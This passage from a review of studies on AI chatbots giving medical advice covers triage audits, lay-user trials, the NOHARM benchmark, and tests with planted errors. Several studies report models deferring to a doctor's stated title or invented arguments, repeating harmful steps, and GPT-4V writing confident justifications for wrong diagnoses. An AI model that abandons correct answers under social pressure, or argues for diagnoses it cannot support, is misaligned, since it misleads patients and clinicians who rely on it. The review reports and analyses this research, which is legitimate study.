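Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes in their basic form, without the added remarks or barriers, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts, and had the models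 either pick a letter or answer freely. Two language models converted the free answers into letters.

| Wording | Form of answer | Right on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 79% | 50% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but under-triage of emergencies was three times as high in the last row as in the first. The format closest to ordinary use did worst, which seems to count against OpenAI's argument, but some of the misses reflect a gap in the scale. It has no letter between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so same-day advice was recorded as C and counted as a miss. For the asthma patient with no measurements, the typical free answer was to be seen within hours that day, at urgent care or an emergency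 department. For ketoacidosis without test results, it was to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not check.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models each chose the emergency letter in at most 6 of 25 attempts. When the same models could answer in their own words, they recommended emergency care every time. The team first concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but dropped that general claim when the results of the larger experiment pointed the other way.

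The asthma vignette that gave only symptoms got mostly C answers in every format, and doctors disagree about whether C is an error. Ramaswamy's three doctors, citing asthma guidelines, said the patient needed to go to an emergency department at once. The doctor who checked the answers for the re-test, one of its authors, did not think this was the only defensible advice. If that doctor is right about both versions of the case, 28 of the original 33 errors were reasonable advice. One doctor's opinion against three is weak evidence, and a panel of emergency physicians who had not worked on either paper could settle the point fairly cheaply.

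The re-test does not show that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies safely, because it used general models through a developer interface, and the product adds its own instructions and features, including the crisis banner. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic form, but four vignettes are too few to show whether it did better or worse than the six models' 17 per cent. The re-test does show that 52 per cent cannot serve as an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in use.

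### Newer versions and real conversations

Products change faster than researchers can publish, so most audits describe a version that few people still use. The EBU study compares results over time, but only for the BBC's answers. The share of these with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent in mid-2025, a drop too large to be chance. The share with factual problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be chance in a sample of a few hundred answers. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some improvement. The second round was also less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, and this may have exaggerated the improvement.

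*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* audits three newer chatbots' answers to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems, and reports less under-triage than the ChatGPT Health test did. Under-triage occurred in 4 of ChatGPT-5.5's 50 answers to high-risk questions, 8 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 11 of Grok 4.1's. ChatGPT-5.5's rate of 8 per cent is far below ChatGPT Health's 88 per cent (28 of 32) on asthma, but the two tests used different questions and marking schemes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

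None of these triage figures comes from a conversation. In the re-test, 60 per cent of the free answers made the advice depend on information the patient had not yet given, such as a glucose reading, and 37 per cent included a direct question to the patient. The researchers graded each opening reply as if it were the final advice. *CARE-Bench* also objects that tests based on a single message cannot show whether a chatbot changes its advice when the patient mentions something new.

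A conversation could be safer or more dangerous than a single answer. The chatbot might ask about ketones and uncover an emergency that wasn't apparent from the first message. But a chatbot can also become less cautious over a long exchange, as ChatGPT did with Sam Nelson. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every chatbot gets the same answers to its questions. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, their own work included. The experiment would still not test how real patients respond, since they may not own a glucose meter or may go back to bed after reading the first reassuring sentence.

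## Experiments in which members of the public take a chatbot's advice

People who consult a chatbot about their health choose which symptoms to mention and then decide what to do about the reply. Audits don't test either step, but a University of Oxford trial tested both and found that people using chatbots did much worse than the same chatbots had done alone.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five actions was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or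 an ambulance. Four other doctors, without knowing those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults took part. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves as the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Naming one condition on the doctors' list counted as a correct answer. Each group gave 600 responses.

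| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | somewhat under half | no significant difference from the chatbot users |

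The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the table's "somewhat under half" is derived from this ratio. Overall, participants chose the right course of action 43 per cent of the time, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The drop from 95 to 34 per cent probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the scoring did not penalise wrong ones, so a model that listed half a dozen had a better chance of including a right one. The course of action is a fairer comparison because people and models alike had to choose exactly one. On that measure, accuracy fell from 56 to about 43 per cent, and someone who always followed a typical model's own choice would still have been wrong in 44 per cent of cases.

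### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when the models had the full scenario. So the rate fell by about 26 percentage points while people were describing the case, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely to find out why. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details a doctor would have asked for.

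In one pair of conversations, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistent responses to similar messages, but only the second user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the three symptoms both users reported can also mean meningitis.

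The second loss happened because the chatbots mixed good suggestions with bad ones. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant relied on the chatbot because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Automation bias doesn't fully explain these results, since people also often passed over correct suggestions. In the terms used for doctors, participants seem to have been poor at both adopting good advice and resisting bad advice.

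People did not notice that the chatbot had failed to help. Compared with the control group, participants who had used GPT-4o were about equally confident in their answers and more likely to recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, a GP who worked on the trial, warning that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The headache conversation supports her warning. But the trial did not find chatbots more dangerous than a web search for choosing care, because the control group chose no better. The chatbot users were worse than the control group at recognising what might be wrong, including the most serious possibilities.

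The researchers also repeated the test with a language model playing the patient, a cheaper method that developers often use. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 61 per cent, both well above the rates for real people. Their scores also did little to predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A chatbot that does well with simulated patients may therefore still fail with real ones.

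### Explanations for right and wrong diagnoses

The Oxford trial could not separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a badly described case, because each conversation was different. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of wrong answers that each layperson saw. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title. The "nearly 800" participants were 623 laypeople and 153 primary care doctors. Another 320 medical students did the doctors' task.

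The laypeople read a short tutorial on telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They then looked at 12 photographs and decided which of the two each one showed. An AI program also gave a diagnosis for each photograph, and it was right for ten and wrong for two. Participants saw the diagnosis in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the program, with similar pictures, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V received the program's diagnosis and wrote reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

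Without help, laypeople were right 69.7 per cent of the time, and with it, 75.8 per cent. The changes below are in percentage points.

| What accompanied the diagnosis | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

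The preprint and the press coverage report these changes as percentages, but the changes are consistent with the overall gain for written explanations only if they are percentage points: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65.

A written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, advice with a written explanation would stop helping once accuracy fell to about 61 per cent, where the gain from correct advice (13.4 × 0.61) roughly equals the loss from wrong advice (21.1 × 0.39). Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurt people more than a right one helped them, and that the overall gain came from having trained a very good model.

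Most of that gain also came from harmless moles. Accuracy on them rose by about 11 points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point, given that half the photographs showed moles and overall accuracy rose by 6 points. Recognizing harmless moles helps by sparing people needless worry, but missing a melanoma can be fatal.

The explanations seldom contained anything made up. In one case the program mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat irregular, but laypeople could not judge how strongly this suggested cancer.

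Poor explanations persuaded people too. When the AI was right, laypeople most clearly preferred GPT-4V's text to heat maps or similar pictures where dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality. Zewe reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

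An ordinary chatbot might do less damage because it can express doubt about its own diagnosis, whereas GPT-4V had to defend someone else's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged GPT-4V to sound confident.

### Doctors, medical students and the order of advice

The doctors, who had practised for six years on average, had a much harder task. They saw a photograph of one of 34 skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The AI's diagnosis alone helped them most and the written explanation least, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed.

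*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall against bad advice. The result supports a weaker claim, because the doctors' accuracy was already so low that it could barely fall. A doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has deferred to the AI, but the score stays the same. Laypeople started at 70 per cent, so their accuracy could fall much further. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that on tasks where doctors start with more right answers, they sometimes abandon them for wrong advice.

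The medical students did the same task as the doctors, so task difficulty did not differ. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they got no photograph right when the AI was wrong. The deferential share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, with a margin of error from nearly 0 to 13. But a student who ignored the AI and failed to recognise those conditions would also count as deferential. Some of the gap may reflect students' weaker knowledge of skin disease rather than greater trust in the AI.

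The experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half gave their own answer first, while the other half saw the AI's answer with the photograph, then reconsidered after the AI's answer had disappeared. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, in those who received written explanations. Xu told Columbia DBMI that explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" even among physicians.

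These figures are less certain than his description suggests. The 153 doctors were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points corresponds to only three or four doctors. In the preprint, the increase among laypeople was not statistically significant, and after both rounds neither laypeople nor doctors were significantly more accurate in one order than the other. People plausibly judge better if they commit to an answer first, and some workflows for doctors now delay the AI's answer for that reason, but this experiment alone is weak evidence for those workflows.

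### People with real problems

Nobody in either experiment was ill. The Oxford participants received £2.25 to imagine a symptom they had read about. Someone with real chest pain would know more about it than a written description could convey and would have more reason to read the reply carefully, but might be too frightened to take it in. The experiments could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people who are ill would use a chatbot's advice.

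In a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem reported that they had followed the advice. The figure was 73 per cent for conversations about health, and 62 per cent among people who had described their problem as very severe. People were about as likely to follow higher-stakes advice as trivial advice.

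This looks like the opposite of the Oxford result, where people often ignored the right suggestion, but following advice to go for a walk is easier than picking the right diagnosis from several. Some people would have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, and nearly 60 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies also reported following its advice. All the figures are self-reported. The advice did people little good, since after two to three weeks their well-being was no better than that of the hobby group.

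The trial cannot show what happens when such advice is bad, because a second model screened every reply and blocked those it judged harmful. Without that filter, 22 participants, or about 1 per cent, would have received at least one potentially harmful message. If people follow harmful advice as readily as safe advice, even that share matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Repeated use of a chatbot could teach people what to ask, or make them worse at judging for themselves. *Althea* (2026), an experiment in which 961 people judged whether claims were true, gives some reason for concern. People who had checked claims with a chatbot did well at first, but at a follow-up session their accuracy had dropped to about 58 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for those who had searched for evidence themselves and 49 per cent for the control group. However, only 46 per cent of the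 searchers returned for the follow-up, compared with 67 to 75 per cent of the other groups, so those who did may have been unusually diligent.

### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

All the chatbots in the Oxford trial are now old. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had phased out the model tested and that its current ones are significantly better at health questions. They probably are better when tested without human users, although *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* found no overall improvement with newer versions among 16 ChatGPT models, all of them now superseded. A more knowledgeable model would not by itself fix the problem in the Oxford trial, because GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when it had the facts.

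A chatbot might help more if it asks for the missing facts. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot. In one, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user, with either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the chatbot chose itself.

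The interviewing versions included the diagnosis that the user had received from a health professional among five suggestions in 72 to 78 per cent of cases. By this measure, they were about 28 per cent more accurate on average. The standard questions had no significant advantage over the chatbot's own. These results support the Oxford finding that chatbots lose accuracy because users leave things out, and they suggest that having the chatbot question users is a fairly simple remedy.

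The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors could not ask questions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some had already been diagnosed when they described their symptoms, which may have made their descriptions more useful than a typical patient's. More importantly, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's suggestions, not what people did about them. Better interviewing addresses the first loss in the Oxford experiment, but a list of five possibilities may make the second worse, because the user still has to choose.

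Xu suggested to Columbia DBMI that consumer chatbots should prepare patients for a conversation with a doctor instead of giving a verdict. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested a similar idea with 5,960 US adults on the Google Health app. It offered them either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two that guided them through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the people who had them more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Participants reported these feelings immediately after the chat, so their answers don't show whether they went on to arrive at the appointment better informed or more convinced of a wrong idea.

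## Tests of what AI writes for doctors: advice, summaries and notes

Doctors can give an AI system test results and examination findings in the correct medical terms, so less information is lost than when members of the public describe their own symptoms. But doctors also ask harder questions, and they use AI to write notes and summaries that colleagues will rely on later. Researchers have graded such advice and notes before any doctor used them, to find out how many errors doctors would have to catch.

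### NOHARM: advice on specialist questions

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) tests AI advice on cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for help. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built it from 100 electronic consultations at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. They changed details such as ages and test values so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then chose ten small changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the advice. The original cases and these 1,000 variants make 1,100 tasks.

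To mark the answers, the researchers compiled a list of actions an answer might recommend, such as ordering a blood count or starting a particular antibiotic. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and merging duplicates left 4,249. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). A model can go wrong by leaving out a highly rated action or by recommending a low-rated one.

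| Severity of the error | Leaving out an action rated | Recommending an action rated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 9 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 |
| Mild | 7 | 3 |

Actions rated 4 to 6 count as uncertain, so a model makes no error whether or not it recommends them. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe; otherwise it is downgraded to moderate.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab. She turned blue, and her blood pressure and heart rate became unstable. She wanted to continue the drug, and her doctor asked whether she could. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with preventive medicines.

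The answers are free text, so two Gemini models pick out the recommendations and match them to the list. On 1,410 items that doctors also marked, the models agreed with the doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another.

For the overall score, a moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much. Suppose a case has one action with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1. An answer that misses only the action weighted 24 covers six of the seven actions, but its weighted coverage is (16 + 4)/44, or 45 per cent.

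### How often the advice could cause severe harm

The first version of NOHARM, released in December 2025, found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. The July 2026 version tests newer systems: 20 general models and four clinical tools, which search medical articles or guidelines before answering. The share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 as the best general model, at 8.9 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick as the worst. The lowest rates therefore came from clinical tools. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors.

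For comparison, the researchers scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. That plan can do harm only by omission, so those should be the cases with at least one action that all three doctors considered essential. A model can make a severe omission only in those cases. If all of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it left out something essential in 8.9/37, or about 24 per cent, of them. The actual figure will be lower if some of its errors were harmful recommendations, but probably still well above 8.9 per cent.

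None of these figures measures how often patients are injured. The questions in NOHARM came from doctors who wanted a specialist's help, and the researchers chose clinically significant cases. Klaus and MacCarthy apply the figures to health answers in general, in an article about the millions of people who consult chatbots, but a chatbot answering a question about hay fever has fewer chances to leave out something vital. The marking is also strict, since an action that the answer implies but doesn't state often counts as an omission. However, the unanimity rule excludes errors that only two of the three doctors considered severe.

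Doctors also leave things out, and generalists who worked on the same cases without AI scored lower than the leading models. The doctors had almost the same instructions as the models, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may not see it as their job to spell out every piece of counselling and follow-up. The comparison may therefore understate how well these doctors would manage the patients.

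The results also depended on the prompt. General models did best when it asked for a complete plan, but many clinical tools did better without this request, probably because their makers had already built in similar instructions. A doctor who types a bare question into a general chatbot may therefore get a less complete answer. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, describes an experiment led by researchers at Mount Sinai in which brief safety reminders reduced the rate of potentially harmful choices across 20 models from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent. Of the 20 models, 19 improved.

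Wu and colleagues also had models check answers before release. This worked best when a strong model made the final check and when it reviewed another model's answer instead of its own, presumably because different models make partly different mistakes. Adding a weaker model at the end could make the advice worse.

### Why the rankings disagree

A hospital that chooses an assistant by test scores could pick a different one depending on the test. Vishwanath and colleagues found in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that general models outperformed specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, whereas NOHARM ranked the clinical tools higher. One possible reason is that NOHARM gives credit for complete plans, which the clinical tools' built-in instructions may encourage, while other benchmarks mostly test knowledge.

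Scores on general tests are a poor guide to safety among the better models. In an earlier 2026 version of NOHARM, which covered 28 recent models, scores on other benchmarks typically accounted for about half of the variation in severe-error rates across all the models, but only 9 per cent among the better half.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a company-run benchmark of missed serious illness, covers more recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a score of 73.5, but the test cannot reliably separate it from the next four: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small, old Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than simply treating every patient as urgent.

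In the first version of Cortico's benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, although it did worst in NOHARM. Cortico has since changed its marking rules. The new rules at first failed three of the company's validation criteria, then passed five of six after Cortico set aside the group of cases that accounted for most of the failures. The current ranking may be better than the old one, but a difference of a few points is no basis for choosing between the leading models.

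### Invented details in the patient's record

NOHARM gives the models accurate information about the patient. Real records can contain mistakes, such as the heart condition that an AI summary added to a healthy London man's file, and a model may build on them. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 invented patient cases. Each contained one made-up laboratory test, physical or scan finding, or medical condition. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the made-up detail.

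Without a warning, the six models did this in 50 to 82 per cent of answers. The researchers then tried a prompt designed to reduce hallucination. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test with GPT-5.

| Model | Built on the invented detail, no warning | Built on it, with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
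| GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |

GPT-5 accepted more invented details than GPT-4o when it was not told to be careful, but far fewer after a warning. It could therefore question most of the false details, but usually did not unless prompted. Okumura found a similar pattern in business advice, where a one-sentence request restored much of the models' missing caution.

A second change was to set the "temperature" to zero, which removes randomness by making the software always pick the highest-scoring token. This made no significant difference. Even without this randomness, the models often treated the invented detail as real.

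As with other planted errors, the percentages do not show how often this happens in a clinic. A model could also get a perfect score by questioning every unfamiliar term, but it would be of little use to a doctor whose patient has a rare disease. A fairer test of a warning would mix invented conditions with rare real ones.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study published in February 2026 that sent more than a million prompts to nine models. Some prompts were real hospital discharge summaries to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. The models sometimes repeated false claims, and their safeguards did not reliably catch those written in familiar clinical language.

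If a summarising tool repeats a false recommendation from a patient's record, the summary is faithful to its source but could harm the patient. If the tool silently removes the recommendation, the next doctor won't know that the record contains an error. The safest response is probably to keep the recommendation and flag it, but a test that checks only whether the summary matches the source gives no credit for the flag.

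### Models that repeat a doctor's mistake

A doctor's opinion can also mislead a model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models were tested at several levels of reasoning, making 21 variants in all. Each variant first worked on each case without a doctor's input. It then received the same case with a doctor's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

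When the doctor's list of diagnoses lacked the correct one, the share of AI answers that included it fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Reasoning seemed to help some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with no reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher reasoning levels, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such trend. A list that included the correct diagnosis raised the share by an average of 20.4 points, but the models could have gained simply by copying it.

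The misleading lists also included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Independent clinicians rated how much harm each step could do. The researchers ran every variant of each case 20 times to see which harmful steps the models repeated.

| Share of harmful steps repeated | Mild harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 88% | 90% | 78% |
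| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59% | 49% | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39% | 34% | 31% | 11% |
| Average of all 21 variants | 58% | 55% | 41% | 32% |

These shares seem to count a step as repeated if it appeared in any of the 20 runs. The exact figures in the last column for the three named models are all multiples of 1/27, which fits a yes-or-no count of 27 potentially fatal steps. If so, a doctor who asks once would see fewer of them. The doctor's misleading list still had a large effect on the average GPT-4o answer, raising the share of the list's harmful steps that appeared by 34 percentage points.

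Lopez and colleagues propose running the same question many times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. With this filter, the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell from 32 to 5 per cent. But if the 32 per cent counts every step that appeared at least once in 20 runs, part of the drop is automatic, because fewer steps will appear 11 times than once, and the improvement over a single answer would be smaller. A simpler remedy, telling the model that the doctor was unsure, also worked in three newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). It recovered accuracy lost to the misleading list and preserved the benefit of a good one.

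The doctor's apparent status also affects the AI's answers. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 308 multiple-choice clinical questions. They attached a doctor's answer to each question and varied only the doctor's title. When its own answer differed from the attached one, Claude Sonnet 5 switched 3.5 per cent of the time if the attached answer was attributed to a medical student and 14.4 per cent if it was attributed to a specialist. A correct answer attributed to a medical student lowered the model's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with no suggestion.

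A claimed record of success had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 4.1 per cent of disagreements when the prompt gave no history, and in 16.6 per cent when it stated that the doctor had been right in all nine previous cases and the model in none. The model had not seen those cases and could not check the claim.

Arguments changed the models' answers more than the speaker's title did. In one test, after the model answered, a doctor called the answer wrong and gave a plausible but invented argument for a different one. The models abandoned about 30 per cent of their initially correct answers. Sound arguments were more effective. When GPT-4o started with a wrong answer, a good argument corrected it 58 per cent of the time when it came from a medical student, and 90 per cent when the same argument came from a specialist. This suggests the models have some ability to distinguish good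 arguments from bad ones, although a model is probably easier to sway on questions it first got wrong, because its confidence in those answers was lower.

A model can improve its score by agreeing with a doctor who is right, but this doesn't do much for the patient, since the doctor already had the answer. A second opinion matters most when the doctor is wrong, and a model that repeats the mistake only makes it seem confirmed. Doctors can avoid this particular problem by asking the model before they reveal their own view. Experiments in which doctors consult a chatbot show whether they notice when its advice is wrong.

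### Errors in AI-written notes

An AI scribe has an easier task than an AI adviser, because the right answer is in the conversation, but it still makes mistakes. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, examined 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of the sentences, or about 191, and classed 44 per cent of these as major. The omission rate was 3.45 per cent. Pimenta works at Tortus AI, a London company that makes AI scribes, so the team had an interest in finding low rates. The study appeared in May 2025, and newer models may do better.

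A rate of 1.47 per cent sounds small, but a doctor signs a whole note, not a sentence. If errors were independent, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contained at least one hallucination would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

About 36 per cent of notes would then contain a hallucination. Major hallucinations occur in about 0.65 per cent of sentences (0.0147 × 0.44), so by the same calculation about 18 per cent of notes would contain one.

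Errors are unlikely to be independent. If the software transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, the wrong name may appear in the history, the assessment and the plan. A noisy room or a long, confusing conversation can also cause several errors in the same note. At a rate of 1.47 per cent, 1,000 notes of 30 sentences each contain about 441 hallucinated sentences whether or not the errors cluster, but clustering puts them in fewer notes.

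| How the 441 hallucinated sentences are spread | Notes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in a note | 441 |
| Independently | 359 |
| Always two together | about 220 |
| Always three together | 147 |

The 36 per cent figure is therefore an illustration, not a measured rate, and is probably too high because mistakes tend to cluster in the same notes. Clustering could also help the doctor, who may check the rest of a note more carefully after finding one mistake. But if the same wrong drug name appears three times, it may look more reliable.

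The omission rate can't be a percentage of the note's sentences, because omitted remarks aren't in the note. Suppose the 3.45 per cent applies to what people said during the consultation. If they said 100 sentences worth recording, the note would omit three or four of them on average. A 30-sentence note would contain an average of 0.44 invented sentences. Omissions would then be about eight times as common as inventions, though many of the omissions would be trivial.

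Omissions are also harder to notice than invented details. A doctor who sees an invented cough in the note can compare it with what the patient said, but finding a missing remark requires recalling the conversation without help from the note, perhaps after seeing a dozen other patients. A good note also leaves out much of what people say, so a gap does not look like an error. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy in passing and the scribe omits it, the note still reads well, and a colleague who was not in the room may assume that there is no allergy.

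Omissions are also hard to notice in advice, and they were the most common severe error in the NOHARM benchmark. Doctors can question a dangerous recommendation, but to notice a missing test they must already know that the patient needs it. Primary care doctors had sent the benchmark's questions to specialists because they were unsure what to do, so doctors asking such questions are poorly placed to catch these omissions.

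## Experiments with doctors and AI tools that classify or score

Research on whether doctors catch AI errors began with tools that are simpler than chatbots and return only a category, a score or an alert. Such advice is easy to study because researchers can deliberately show doctors a wrong label and count how many repeat it. Experiments published between 2021 and 2023 found large losses in doctors' accuracy. Two pathology experiments from 2026 found far smaller losses, mainly because they measured the harm differently and, in one experiment, because the advice was seldom wrong.

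### Advice with a human or an AI label

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

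The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated advice labelled as AI as poorer, but wrong advice misled them about as much under either label. The published figures imply that radiologists were right about 50 per cent of the time with wrong advice and 90 per cent with right advice. For the other doctors, the figures were about 38 and 75 per cent. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, but nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the number is unknown.

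Gaube and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that some doctors are much more susceptible than others. They found that 28 per cent of radiologists got both wrong-advice cases right and 28 per cent got both wrong. If every radiologist had the same 50 per cent chance on each case, luck alone would put about 25 per cent in each group. The effect of the X-rays was clearer. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy on two images that required a look behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss abnormalities.

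### Mammograms with planted errors

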